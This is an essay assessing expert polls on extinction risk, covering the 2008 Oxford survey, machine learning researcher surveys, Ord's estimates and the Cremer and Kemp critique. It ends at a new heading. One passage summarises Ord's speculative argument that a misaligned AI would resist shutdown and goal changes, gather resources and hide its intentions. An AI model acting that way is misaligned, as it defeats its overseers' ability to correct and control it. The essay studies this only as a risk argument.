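# Expert Polls as Grounds for Judging a Research Agenda, and the Evidence Their Critics Owe

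## Which expert polls are in dispute, and what do the critics say about them?

Existential risk research is the study of events that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, such as nuclear war, engineered pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence. The field took shape in the early 2000s, largely around the work of the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Researchers can't calculate a rate of human extinction from past cases because there are none, so when they want a number for the danger, they often ask people who have thought about it. The answers appear in books, cost-effectiveness studies and arguments over whether a research agenda (a set of questions, assumptions and methods that a group of researchers shares) deserves support.

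An expert poll is a survey, usually a single questionnaire, that asks people chosen for their expertise what they believe or how likely they think something is. In structured elicitation, the organisers may also train the experts, have them discuss the question, set them test questions, or give extra weight to those who did well on the tests. Extinction risk is the chance that all humans die, while existential risk also includes other events that would destroy humanity's long-term potential, such as a permanent dictatorship.

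A few terms from survey research recur in the dispute. The sampling frame is the list from which organisers choose whom to invite, and the response rate is the share of invited people who answer. Non-response bias arises when the people who answer hold different opinions from those who do not. A framing effect is a change in answers caused by a question's wording or format. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 10 percent chance, about one in ten of them happens.

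Two polls are central to the argument. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports the answers of people who attended a conference in Oxford. In 2016 Katja Grace and four colleagues surveyed machine learning researchers about the future of AI. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, who ran neither poll, gave his own estimates of the risks in *The Precipice* (2020) and cited the machine learning survey.

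The main critics are Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who worked at research centres on existential risk in Oxford and Cambridge when they wrote *Democratising Risk* (2021). They object in one sentence to Ord's use of the machine learning survey, as part of a much longer case against what they call the techno-utopian approach. That approach is existential risk research built on transhumanism (the view that enhanced or posthuman forms of life are worth pursuing), total utilitarianism (the more well-being in total, the better) and strong longtermism (in some choices, effects on the far future should decide). They also argue that the approach is unrepresentative of what people believe, a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

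### The 2008 survey

The conference was the Global Catastrophic Risk Conference, held in Oxford on 17–20 July 2008. Sandberg and Bostrom, both of the university's Future of Humanity Institute, circulated what they call an informal survey among the participants. It asked for a best guess at the chance of various disasters before 2100. For each of eight causes, participants could put a probability on at least a million deaths, at least a billion deaths, and human extinction. A separate question asked about the overall risk of extinction. These were the median answers:

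| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
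| All nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
| Overall | – | – | 19% |

The 19 percent is the median answer to a separate question, not the sum of the rows above it. Those rows add up to about 17.6 percent, and they overlap because the row for all wars includes nuclear wars.

The median estimate for AI is 5 percent both for a billion deaths and for extinction, whereas the median for natural pandemics is a hundred times lower for extinction than for a billion deaths. Respondents seem to have thought that an AI disaster, once it was large enough, would kill everyone. That is a theory about how AI would behave, and the report gives the medians without the respondents' reasons.

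The report says almost nothing about the respondents except that they took part in the conference. It doesn't give their number, the response rate or anyone's field or training, so readers cannot tell whether the 2 percent for engineered pandemics came mostly from virologists or mostly from philosophers. An appendix plots the individual answers as grey dots, which show roughly how many people answered and how widely they differed, but not who held which view. Calling this an expert poll is therefore generous. People who travel to a conference on global catastrophes probably also take them more seriously than colleagues who stay at home, and even a perfect response rate would not have corrected for that, because only participants were surveyed.

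Sandberg and Bostrom tell readers, for good reasons, to take the results "with a grain of salt". They left blank answers out of the calculation, although some blanks might have meant "zero" rather than "no opinion". If a third of the participants left the extinction question blank because they thought the event impossible, the median for the whole group would be the lower quartile of the written answers. If more than half did so, the median would be zero.

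They also warn of cognitive biases. One is unpacking bias, the tendency to give an event a higher probability once someone has spelled out the ways it could happen, as a form listing eight causes of mass death does. Another is the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. They add "old-fashioned optimism and pessimism" to the list.

They also did not mean the list of causes to be complete. Participants wrote in other risks, including totalitarian world government, climate-induced disasters, asteroid impacts and physics experiments. When asked what they would recommend to policymakers, participants disagreed about nanotechnology, AI and cognitive enhancement. Some wanted no funding for such work, while others wanted crash programmes to get the technologies into the right hands first.

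David Thorstad, a philosopher who doubts that the risk is so high, has since listed the 19 percent with Ord's 1 in 6 and the astronomer Martin Rees's 1 in 2 as examples of pessimism about this century. The three figures are estimates of different things. The conference participants were guessing at the chance of extinction before 2100. Ord's figure is for existential catastrophe over roughly the next hundred years, which includes outcomes that people survive, and Rees's is for the collapse of civilisation. Cremer and Kemp rightly complain that journalists keep reporting Ord's 1 in 6 as a chance of extinction.

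### One figure in a cost-effectiveness study

The survey's numbers for pandemics went on to do real work. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, asked whether it is worth paying to prevent the very worst biological disasters, and computed the cost of saving one year of life as

C / (N × L × R)

where C is the cost of the programme, N the number of such disasters to expect in a century, L the life-years lost in each, and R the share of the risk that the programme removes. They set C at $250 billion, roughly the price of bringing the world's human and animal health systems up to minimum standards and keeping them there for a century. They took R to be 1 percent for extinction-level events. For L they assumed ten billion people living on for 1.6 million years, or about 10^16 life-years.

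They took N from the 2008 survey, where the estimated chance of extinction was 0.05 percent from a natural pandemic and 2 percent from an engineered one. With N at 0.02, the formula gives $250 billion divided by 2 trillion life-years, or 12.5 cents per life-year.

The survey asked for exactly the quantity Millett and Snyder-Beattie needed, but they call its estimates "likely highly subjective and unreliable" because it did not account for response bias and nobody had calibrated the respondents beforehand. So they repeated the calculation with two models that use no poll.

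One of these models starts from a risk assessment by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, which estimated the yearly chance that an accident in American research on dangerous pathogens would start a pandemic at between 0.002 and 0.1 percent. They doubled this to account for deliberate misuse, multiplied it by four to include research in other countries, and assumed that one such pandemic in 10,000 would end in extinction, a figure they admit is somewhat arbitrary. Their other model extrapolates from past attacks and wars. In chemical and biological terrorism, attacks that kill ten times as many people are about a third as common. They extended that pattern to attacks with more than five billion deaths, did the same for wars with a slightly different ratio, and assumed that a tenth of such events would cause human extinction.

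The results differ enormously:

| Source of the risk figure | Extinction risk per century | Cost per life-year, future lives counted in full | Cost with a 1% discount rate | Cost with a 5% discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 survey | 0.05% to 2% | $0.125 to $5 | $770 to $30,000 | $1,300 to $52,000 |
| Pathogen research | 0.00016% to 0.008% | $31 to $1,600 | $190,000 to $9.7 million | $330,000 to $16 million |
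| Past attacks and wars | 0.005% to 0.014% | $18 to $50 | $110,000 to $310,000 | $190,000 to $500,000 |

The survey's highest risk estimate is about 140 times higher than that of the model based on past attacks and wars, and 250 times higher than that of the model based on pathogen research.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie's main conclusion does not depend on the survey. If future lives count in full, preventing extinction costs far less per life-year under every model than measures against small and medium biological attacks, which cost at least $250,000 per life-year on the same method. The survey matters for a government that discounts the future. Millett and Snyder-Beattie treat $100,000 per year of healthy life as a reasonable price for health care in rich countries, and at the two discount rates they test, 1 and 5 percent, only the survey-based estimate puts the cost of preventing extinction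 below that. They acknowledge that health care is the better purchase on the more conservative models. The claim that extinction prevention can compete with health care on short-term grounds therefore depends on a survey from one conference.

Thorstad's objection to the study is about something else. He leaves the three risk figures alone and attacks the life-years. The formula credits a programme with 10^16 life-years whenever it averts a biological extinction, as if nothing else could kill humanity over the following 1.6 million years. It also treats the 1 percent cut in risk as though it lasted for that whole period. He supposes instead that humanity faces a total risk r in every century, of which b is biological, and that the programme lowers b by 1 percent in this century only. The expected gain is then

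10^12 × 0.01 × b / r life-years,

where 10^12 is the number of life-years in a century with ten billion people. The higher the total risk, the less it is worth to survive any one part of it, because some other disaster is likely to follow.

If total risk is 20 percent per century, the survey's 2 percent estimate for engineered pandemics gives a cost of $250 per life-year instead of 12.5 cents. The other two models give about $35,000 and $60,000 at best. Thorstad's benchmark, drawn from the best charities that help people alive today, is $50 to $200. If total risk is only 5 percent, the survey's figure falls to about $63, within the benchmark, but the other two models still give roughly $9,000 or more. His correction therefore makes the poll more important to the case for biosecurity than it was in the original paper, because nothing else in the study still supports that case.

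The correction also shows how selectively the calculation used the survey. The same participants who gave 2 percent for engineered pandemics gave 19 percent for extinction overall. Anyone who accepts both numbers and expects the risk to stay at 19 percent per century should set r to 0.19, which makes the cost about $240 per life-year. A defender can fairly reply that risk may fall sharply after this century, and that a steady 19 percent over thousands of centuries is itself a bold assumption. But the survey cannot help settle this, because it included no questions about later centuries.

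### What Ord took from the machine learning survey

Ord's own best estimates are a 1 in 10 chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with human values) over the next century, and a 1 in 6 chance from all causes together. The survey appears at three points in the reasoning around these estimates, each time for a different purpose.

Ord first uses the survey as evidence on dates. It asked more than 300 leading researchers in machine learning when AI would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. On average they gave a 50 percent chance of this by 2061 and a 10 percent chance by 2025. (In the much larger survey of October 2023, which Stein-Perlman, Salvatier and colleagues report, the 50 percent date for a similar milestone was 2047.) Ord tells his readers to interpret the result with care. He takes it as a measure of what experts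 find plausible, notes that they disagreed a lot, and concludes only that researchers in the field do not regard human-level AI as an impossible dream. He calls this a "starting point" for assessing the risks.

A few pages later, Ord uses the survey to answer the AI researcher Oren Etzioni, who had called the existential danger "very much a fringe argument" and held that people who actually work on AI do not share the worry. Ord names prominent researchers who do share it, such as Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook, and Shane Legg of DeepMind. He then cites the survey, in which 70 percent of the researchers agreed with Russell's broad argument about why advanced AI might be dangerous, and 48 percent wanted society to give AI safety research more priority, against 12 percent who wanted less. Half of them gave at least a 5 percent chance that the long-run effect would be "extremely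 bad (e.g., human extinction)". Grace (2023), in *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?*, reports the same median of 5 percent from the 2022 round.

The third point is Ord's estimate of 1 in 10. He explains, "very roughly", that he starts from the expert community's overall view, which he puts at something like a one in two chance that AI agents able to outperform humans at almost every task will arrive in the coming century. He then judges how likely such agents would be to take control of the future. That second probability must be about 1 in 5 to give an estimate of 1 in 10.

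The 1 in 5 comes from the chapter's argument, not from a survey. The chapter argues that many AI systems learn by maximising a reward, and that nobody yet knows how to write human values into one. On this argument, a capable system with a slightly wrong reward would have reason to avoid being switched off, since it receives no reward while it is off. It would have similar reasons to resist changes to its goals, gather resources, and hide its intentions until humans could no longer stop it. Ord calls the case speculative, and the most speculative for any major risk in his book. Readers have to judge how well the argument supports the 1 in 5, and the opinions of 300 researchers about dates don't help them do that.

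The 1 in 6 combines the separate risks. After AI, the largest are engineered pandemics and unforeseen man-made dangers, at 1 in 30 each, and other man-made dangers, at 1 in 50. Nuclear war and climate change are at 1 in 1,000 each. If the risks are treated as independent, they combine to a little under 18 percent, which Ord reports as 1 in 6. He warns that each figure could easily be three times too high or too low, and that the total is very sensitive to the top few risks, which are among the least understood. With AI at 1 in 100, the total falls to somewhat under 10 percent. He thinks a 1 in 100 chance of existential catastrophe from AI would still make it a key global priority, so the lower figure would not change much in practice.

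### Does the estimate "rely on" the survey?

In section 4.1 of their paper, Cremer and Kemp write that Ord's probability estimate for AI "relies on a survey of machine learning researchers", and that this survey has questionable methodological value for determining whether AI is an existential risk. They add that Ord recommends research into aligned AI rather than delaying or stopping AI, and they think such choices follow from assumptions that readers cannot easily check.

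Set against the book, the claim is half right. One of the two factors behind the 1 in 10, the chance that human-level AI arrives this century, does come from expert opinion, and the survey is the main evidence Ord offers for what that opinion is. If the survey had misled him and the true figure were one in four, his method would give 1 in 20. But the other factor is his own. Had he relied on the researchers for the danger as well as for the dates, he would have multiplied one half by their median of 5 percent and arrived at about 2.5 percent, a quarter of the number he published. (Medians do not strictly multiply in this way, though the gap is too wide for that to explain.)

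The qualification in their sentence causes a further difficulty, because Ord did not use the survey to judge whether AI is an existential risk, for which it may well be a poor guide. He used it in the passage on dates as evidence of whether experts consider human-level AI plausible, and in the passage on Etzioni as evidence of what AI researchers think. A survey of AI researchers is the natural evidence of their views, subject to the usual questions about who answered and how the organisers worded the question.

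None of this makes the 1 in 10 more reliable. An estimate that relies less on a poll depends more on its author's judgment, and nobody can check Ord's 1 in 5 by repeating a survey. Cremer and Kemp make a more relevant objection in their section 4.4, which would stand even if every survey in the field were faultless. They write that it is unclear how anyone would evaluate the accuracy of Ord's figures, or whether his method justifies the scientific credibility that numbers suggest to lay readers. The same section cites the biosecurity study by Millett and Snyder-Beattie as an example of expected-value reasoning in a field where the probabilities are deeply uncertain.

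### One survey cited for two purposes

The sentence in section 4.1 has three references. Number 53 is the machine learning survey itself, in the version that Grace, Salvatier, Dafoe, Zhang and Evans published in 2018. Cremer and Kemp cite numbers 54 and 55 to support their doubt about its method. One is Cremer's article on expert disagreement over deep learning, and the other is her paper with Jess Whittlestone on warning signs of transformative progress in AI. In the passage itself, Cremer and Kemp name no particular fault, such as a low response rate or a misleading question.

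In section 4.2, the critics use the survey again, this time to support their own argument that the field is too confident in ranking AI above dangers with more data behind them, such as climate change. They point to "strong expert disagreement regarding risks from AI" (references 53 and 54) as a sign of how debatable the case is.

These two uses of a poll are compatible in principle, even if they look inconsistent. To show that experts disagree, a poll only has to include some qualified people on each side. To give a usable probability, it has to include them in the right proportions, and their answers have to be well calibrated. Suppose that 100 of 400 invited researchers reply, with 50 putting the risk at 1 percent or less and 50 at 20 percent or more. Suppose also that the 300 who didn't reply would all have said 1 percent or less. The median for the whole group would then be 1 percent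 or less, and any figure between the two estimates taken from the replies would be badly wrong. The disagreement would still be real, because 50 researchers would hold the high estimate, but they would make up an eighth of the group instead of half, and "strong" may no longer be the right word for it.

Disagreement is also by itself a reason to distrust the median, because when experts split into two camps, the middle value may be a number that almost nobody believes. Cremer and Kemp may have this in mind, since they cite Cremer's article on disagreement in both places. If so, Ord had already granted part of the point when he told his readers that the experts disagreed a lot.

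Whether the second use survives depends on what is wrong with the survey. A critic who rejects it for its narrow sample can still safely cite its spread of answers, but one who rejects it for its vague wording cannot. Too narrow a sample tends to hide disagreement. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face complained that the organisers of the later, larger survey had widened their list of conferences but still left out those devoted to ethics and AI. If researchers at those conferences think differently, the true spread of opinion is wider than the published one, and the argument in section 4.2 still holds. Vague wording tends to exaggerate disagreement. Two researchers who agree about AI can give very different answers if one reads "extremely bad" as extinction and the other includes a lasting tyranny, and some of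 the apparent disagreement is then only a difference in reading.

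## When is agreement among experts evidence that a claim is true?

A poll can accurately measure what experts believe without showing that they are right. If someone had polled every stomach specialist in the world in 1970, and all of them had replied, the result would have been a complete record of their opinion. A large majority would have blamed ulcers on excess acid, but researchers later found that bacteria caused most ulcers.

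Ord used the machine learning survey for two purposes. To answer Etzioni, he only needed to know what AI researchers believe. To estimate the risk himself, he also needed them to be roughly right about the chance of human-level AI this century. Whether they are depends on how reliable they are and how they came to agree, and few questionnaires collect evidence on either.

### How a novice can choose between experts

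In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asks how a novice can reasonably decide which of two disagreeing experts to trust. He lists five kinds of evidence: the arguments each expert gives, the number of other experts who agree, credentials and other ratings, signs of interest or bias, and past success.

Most of these are hard for a novice to use. An expert's argument usually depends on technical premises that the novice can't check, although he may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves several standing. Goldman treats this as a modest sign of expertise, because skilled debaters can look better informed than they are. Experts' interests are easier to find out about. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38 percent of the reports sponsored by non-profit organisations but only 5 percent of those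 sponsored by drug companies. A bias that a whole field shares is much harder to spot. If researchers habitually overstate their evidence to attract funding, asking another researcher from the same field doesn't help.

Goldman thinks experts' past success may be the best guide to their reliability, because anyone can eventually check a prediction that only a specialist can assess today. Ordinary people can't tell now whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether it happens. Experts on extinction can build such a record only on smaller, nearer-term questions.

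"Expert" is also ambiguous. In Goldman's strong sense, an expert has many true beliefs about the main questions of a field and can work out true answers to new ones. In his weak sense, an expert only has to know the evidence, the arguments and what other researchers make of them, and may be largely wrong about the main questions. Poll organisers can confirm that people have published on AI or on pandemics, which is good evidence of weak expertise, but they cannot yet confirm that anyone is an expert in the strong sense on whether humanity will survive the century.

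### Do extra believers add anything?

Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Once a novice has taken the guru's opinion into account, he argues, the followers add nothing, however many there are. He shows this with Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence. The weight of an expert X's belief in a hypothesis H is the ratio

P(X believes H, given that H is true) / P(X believes H, given that H is false).

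If X believes 80 percent of true hypotheses and 20 percent of false ones, the ratio is 4, and a novice who started at 50 percent should move to 80 percent. When a second expert, Y, also believes H, the novice multiplies by a further ratio:

P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is true) / P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is false).

If Y works alone and is as good as X, this ratio is also 4, and the novice moves to about 94 percent. A blind follower believes H in both cases, so his ratio is 1 and the novice stays at 80 percent. His ratio is still 1 if he adopts only 40 percent of X's opinions, as long as he adopts true and false ones at the same rate. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector. A colleague who checks X's reasoning and endorses 90 percent of X's true claims and 60 percent of the false ones has a ratio of 1.5, which moves the novice to about 86 percent.

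So a small group can outweigh a large one if its members are more reliable or more independent of each other. Goldman would not tell a novice to side with creationists even if they outnumbered evolutionary biologists. He also rejects the philosopher John Pollock's suggestion that novices may presume experts to be independent until they learn otherwise, because people in one field very often get their views from the same person. Existential risk research is a plausible example, since some of its researchers probably agree with each other because they got their views from Bostrom. Their agreement counts for more if they would have rejected a bad argument.

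People easily overlook whether agreeing sources are independent. In experiments by Yousif et al. (2019), participants failed to distinguish a true consensus, in which several sources separately support a claim, from a false one, in which several reports repeat a single source. They failed to do so even right after saying that a true consensus was more believable.

In *When experts disagree*, David Coady (2006) argues that Goldman's principle is false and gives a qualified defence of siding with the majority of experts. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, illustrate his argument with the example of a weather forecaster. The people who repeat her forecasts may be good at judging forecasters even if they are bad at predicting the weather. If so, their trust is evidence that she is good at her job.

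In a hypothetical example, a novice has no idea whether tomorrow will be cold, and thinks it equally likely that the forecaster is right 90 percent of the time or only half the time. When she predicts a cold day, he should be 70 percent confident of one. He then learns that a neighbour, who knows her record and would have ignored a bad forecaster, has accepted the forecast. The neighbour knows nothing about the weather, but the neighbour's acceptance shows that the forecaster is right 90 percent of the time, so the novice can now be 90 percent confident.

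Goldman could accept this example. The neighbour is more likely to follow the forecaster when she is right than when she is wrong, because good forecasters are right more often, so from the novice's point of view he is not a non-discriminating reflector. The effect also ends quickly, because once the novice is sure that the forecaster is good, more neighbours who follow her add no evidence.

Jennifer Lackey makes a related reply, which Zach Barnett's *Belief Dependence* sets out and then criticises. Someone may accept a colleague's view only after considering whether she is reliable, watching for contrary evidence and comparing her claim with what he already believes. Lackey calls this autonomous dependence and holds that his agreement then adds evidence of its own. On her view, a person who merely parrots the colleague is not forming beliefs rationally and so is not the equal of the other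 experts. Lackey thinks this is enough to explain why his opinion adds nothing, without any principle about independence.

Barnett describes a case in which everybody is rational. One woman judges the sex of chickens from their head movements, while millions of people judge it from the way they strut. Each method is right 90 percent of the time, and nobody misapplies it. If she calls a chicken female and the millions call it male, an onlooker should think the two answers equally likely, because the millions have in effect run one test. Barnett proposes to judge how dependent opinions are by how well an outsider could have predicted some of them from the others. Once one strut-watcher has answered, the outsider knows what the rest will say, so their answers add no information.

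Barnett's idea helps in comparing polls. People who travelled to Oxford for a conference on global catastrophes could be expected to rate the danger high. It was much less predictable that half of a sample of machine learning researchers would see at least a 5 percent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. Other things being equal, the researchers' answers are therefore more informative about the danger.

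### How much do large numbers help?

The case for trusting a majority goes back to the jury theorem, published in 1785 by the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet. In its simplest form, the theorem assumes that a group votes on a question with two possible answers, one of which is right, that every member has the same chance, above one half, of being right, and that their errors are independent. The majority is then more likely to be right than any single member, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. If independent judges are each right 60 percent of the time, a majority of 11 is right about 75 percent of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98 percent.

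If each judge is right only 40 percent of the time, then by the same arithmetic a majority of 11 is right about 25 percent of the time. The philosopher Moti Mizrahi has argued from studies of expert performance that an expert's opinion is not significantly more likely to be true than a novice's, or even than its own denial. That is a sweeping claim about every field, but he is right to question whether experts do better than chance, because a larger sample cannot make up for respondents who don't.

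Independence is the assumption that real experts are least likely to meet. They read the same papers, learn from the same teachers and make some of the same mistakes. Extinction polls also ask for probabilities instead of votes, so the useful calculation is about averages. Suppose that n people give estimates and the organisers take the mean. Let r be the correlation between the errors of any two of them, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means that everyone makes the same one. If each person's error has variance s², the variance of the error in the mean is

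(s² / n) × (1 + (n − 1)r).

Without correlation it would be s² / n. So the group is as accurate as a smaller group of independent people, whose number is

n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

The October 2023 survey of AI researchers had 2,778 respondents. If the correlation r between any two respondents' errors were 0.1, their average answer would be about as reliable as that of 10 independent respondents. Averaging a large group's answers cancels the errors peculiar to each person but not the error they share, so the equivalent number of independent respondents can never exceed 1/r.

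| Correlation between errors (r) | Independent respondents equivalent to 100 | Independent respondents equivalent to 2,778 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 2,778 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 97 |
| 0.1 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

Large polls of experts are much better at showing what a profession thinks than at showing whether it is right. With r at 0.1, the extra 2,678 people add less evidence about AI than one independent respondent would. But if the sample is random, going from 100 to 2,778 people cuts the margin of error on the percentage who hold an opinion from about 10 points either way to about 2.

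The formula assumes that everyone is equally accurate, that every answer gets the same weight, and that r is the same for every pair. In practice, people from the same laboratory or school of thought share more errors than people from rival ones, so one respondent from a rival school can add more information than another hundred from a school already in the sample. The formula is also meant for means and is only a rough guide to medians, which most polls in this field report. Finally, it assumes that shared errors are equally likely to go in either direction. A novice who has reason to think that a profession leans towards alarm or complacency should correct for that lean as well as discount the number of respondents.

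Nobody knows r, the correlation between experts' errors, for questions about extinction, because researchers can measure errors only where they know the truth. Similar answers don't show that r is high, since two people who agree because both are right share no error. The value of 0.1 is an illustration, and anyone who uses this formula to dismiss a poll should explain why the experts' errors would be correlated.

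### People who study a danger usually believed in it first

Experts may agree because of how people enter their field. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 students already think a certain danger is serious. If 20 percent of those 100 and 1 percent of the other 900 go on to study it, the new field will have 29 members, 20 of whom think the danger is serious. A poll taken before these specialists had learned anything would show that 69 percent of them take the danger seriously, compared with 10 percent of the original students.

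In *What Do Philosophers Believe?* (2014), Bourget and Chalmers report that about 15 percent of the philosophers they surveyed accepted or leaned towards theism, compared with about 70 percent of specialists in the philosophy of religion. An atheist can explain this gap without treating it as evidence for theism, because religious people probably have more reason to choose the subject.

Agreement within a field can grow because people who disagree leave. A researcher who comes to think that no pandemic could kill everyone has less reason to stay in a field that exists to prevent such a pandemic, and if she leaves, later polls of the field won't include her.

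Specialists know the arguments best and have usually met the objections an outsider would raise. An outsider's low estimate may only mean that he has never thought about the matter. Doctors presumably go into oncology because they already think cancer is important, and nobody discounts their views on tumours for that reason. But oncologists can also point to trials and survival rates, which outsiders can check.

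Specialists may well know more than other people, but they may well also have entered the field because they already believed the claim. A single poll cannot separate these two effects. Researchers could learn more by asking people for their estimates when they enter the field and again five years later. A better test would be to pay able people with no prior interest in the field to study the arguments, and see whether their estimates move towards those of the specialists.

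For machine learning researchers, self-selection probably works in the other direction. They chose to build AI and many of them earn their living from it, so any bias from their choice of career should make them underrate the danger. Their concern is therefore harder to attribute to bias than that of the conference participants in Oxford. But knowing how to train a model doesn't make them experts on extinction, because the chance that humanity loses control of one also depends on governments, companies and wars.

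### When does a consensus amount to knowledge?

In *When is consensus knowledge based?*, Boaz Miller looks for the best explanation of an agreement. Researchers may agree because they know something, but also because they share a bias, were lucky, or have a reason to agree in public. In 1956, for example, leading geneticists drafted a report for the US National Academy of Sciences that hid their major disagreements about safe levels of radiation. They feared that physicists would otherwise take over the subject, and they thought the public could not cope with scientific uncertainty. An anonymous poll might have revealed the disagreements, which is one advantage of a questionnaire over a joint statement.

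Miller argues that knowledge is the best explanation for a consensus that meets three conditions, each a matter of degree. The first, which he calls "social calibration", is that the researchers share standards of evidence, formal methods and a basic picture of what they are studying, so that they really agree on the same thing. He doubts that the 1994 United Nations population conference in Cairo met this condition, where delegates could sign one document because terms such as "reproductive rights" were open to several readings.

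Miller's next condition is apparent consilience. The consensus must draw on varied lines of evidence that all seem to agree, and its members must not ignore or suppress evidence against it. Miller prefers this condition to Goldman's independence because scientists constantly rely on each other's results and argue with each other before settling on a view. Most people think this improves the conclusion, even though it makes the individual opinions less independent.

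The remaining condition is social diversity. Suppose several kinds of study all suggest that passive smoking does not cause lung cancer, and a reader then learns that tobacco companies supported them all. The evidence still looks varied, but knowledge is no longer the best explanation of the agreement. Miller therefore wants a consensus to include people with different backgrounds and financial ties. Diversity also protects against biases that nobody has thought of, much as random assignment does in a medical trial.

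The old belief that bacteria did not cause ulcers shows why he asks for so much. An influential 1954 paper seemed to have refuted the bacterial theory, and its author had far more standing than the theory's supporters. Physiologists thought the stomach was too acidic for bacteria. Drug companies were selling antacids that patients had to keep taking, so they had little reason to support a theory that implied patients needed only a single course of antibiotics. These influences had separate origins but all pushed people towards the same mistake, so a mixed group could agree and still be wrong.

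Polls often do badly on social calibration. Miller draws on the social theorist Steve Fuller, who calls an agreement accidental when people arrive at the same belief separately and for their own reasons. Fuller's standard example is agreement among a random group of people in a survey. Pollsters do not check that everyone understands the question in the same way, and they can change the apparent consensus by rewording it. Miller accepts that accidental agreement cannot count as shared knowledge. The same worry applies to the AI researchers who gave a probability for an "extremely bad" outcome, since they may have had different outcomes in mind.

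Peter Vickers, a philosopher of science at Durham University, has proposed a simpler test. In *Identifying Future-Proof Science* (2022), he argues that a claim is safe from being overturned if at least 95 percent of the relevant scientists would call it an established fact, provided that their community is large, international and diverse. He defends the threshold on the grounds that he finds no claim in the history of science that met it and was later overturned. But historians usually have to guess what percentage of scientists believed something. The acid theory would be a counterexample if 95 percent of the relevant researchers in 1970 would have called it an established fact and their community was diverse enough, though this is hard to tell without a poll from the time.

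Vickers and colleagues have since tried to supply such polls. For *Development of a Novel Methodology for Ascertaining Scientific Opinion and Extent of Agreement* (2024), coordinators at 30 institutions in 12 countries emailed 20,085 scientists and asked them to rate one statement, that science has put it beyond reasonable doubt that a virus causes COVID-19. The survey took about ten seconds, and 6,807 people (34 percent) answered. Short polls like this can show how widely scientists accept a finding, but they are less suited to extinction risk, where few researchers would call any particular probability an established fact. In the AI survey that Ord cites, even the most popular item, Russell's broad argument, drew only 70 percent agreement, well short of Vickers's 95 percent threshold. Vickers offers that threshold as a sufficient condition, however, so a claim that misses it may still be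 true, and may deserve study even if it is probably false.

### Climate change as a test case

These standards can be applied to the dispute over climate change, in which both sides counted scientists. From 1998 the Oregon Institute of Science and Medicine, a small private institute, circulated a petition stating that there was no convincing evidence of catastrophic warming from greenhouse gases. More than 31,000 people eventually signed it. Anyone with a degree in a relevant science could sign, and the organisers counted 39 climatologists among the signatories. They had no way to record those who read the petition and disagreed. Since millions of Americans were qualified to sign, 31,000 signatures are compatible with almost any level of support among them.

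For *Examining the Scientific Consensus on Climate Change*, Doran and Zimmerman (2009) invited a list of 10,257 earth scientists at universities and research institutes to take a survey, and 3,146 answered. Of these, 82 percent thought human activity was a significant factor in changing global temperatures. Among specialists who published mostly on climate change, 75 of 77 thought so, which is the source of one well-known figure of 97 percent. The group of specialists was small, and about 70 percent of those invited did not reply, but readers know whom Doran and Zimmerman asked and how many said no.

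The petition and the survey also covered different claims. A scientist could believe that humans are warming the planet and still doubt that the result will be catastrophic. The petition was poor evidence even about its own claim, but a consensus on the cause of warming does not by itself show how bad the warming will be.

Cook and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying the Consensus on Anthropogenic Global Warming in the Scientific Literature*, counted papers instead of people. They read 11,944 abstracts and found that about two-thirds took no position on the cause of warming. Of the abstracts that took a position, 97 percent endorsed a human cause. When they asked authors to rate their own papers, 97 percent of the papers rated as taking a position also endorsed a human cause. The economist Richard Tol criticized their methods but granted that the literature overwhelmingly supports a human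 cause.

Later surveys used larger samples and a stricter question. *Consensus Revisited* (Myers et al., 2021) found that 91 percent of 2,780 earth scientists thought the planet was warming mostly because of human activity. Among 153 climate experts, the figure was almost 99 percent.

Agreement rises with specialisation in all these surveys, but a sceptic can object that it would also rise if worried people chose to become climatologists. The polls alone cannot answer that objection. A better answer is that the conclusion draws on thermometers, satellites, ocean measurements, ice cores and the physics of carbon dioxide, which different groups study with different methods. Some of the people who checked it had not expected to agree. The physicist Richard Muller doubted the temperature records and set up a project to re-examine them, partly with money from a foundation of the industrialist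 Charles Koch, who had funded opponents of climate policy. In 2012 Muller announced that the warming was real and that humans had caused almost all of it. On Barnett's account, his agreement was strong evidence because few people would have predicted it.

The survey by Myers and colleagues had two more respondents than the 2023 survey of AI researchers. By the correlation formula, two polls of that size carry the same weight if r is the same, but climate scientists also have measurements that would support their conclusion even without a poll. The AI researchers' median estimate of 5 percent for an extremely bad outcome has no comparable measurements behind it, so its credibility depends much more on how good their judgment is.

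## Can a poll show whether a research agenda is worth pursuing?

Even if the AI researchers' judgment is good and the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction really is 5 percent, a funder couldn't tell from this whether a particular AI safety project deserves money. An estimate near zero wouldn't by itself make the project a waste either. The funder also has to ask what the work costs, who is already doing it, how likely it is to succeed, and how much success would help.

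### Accepting a theory and pursuing it

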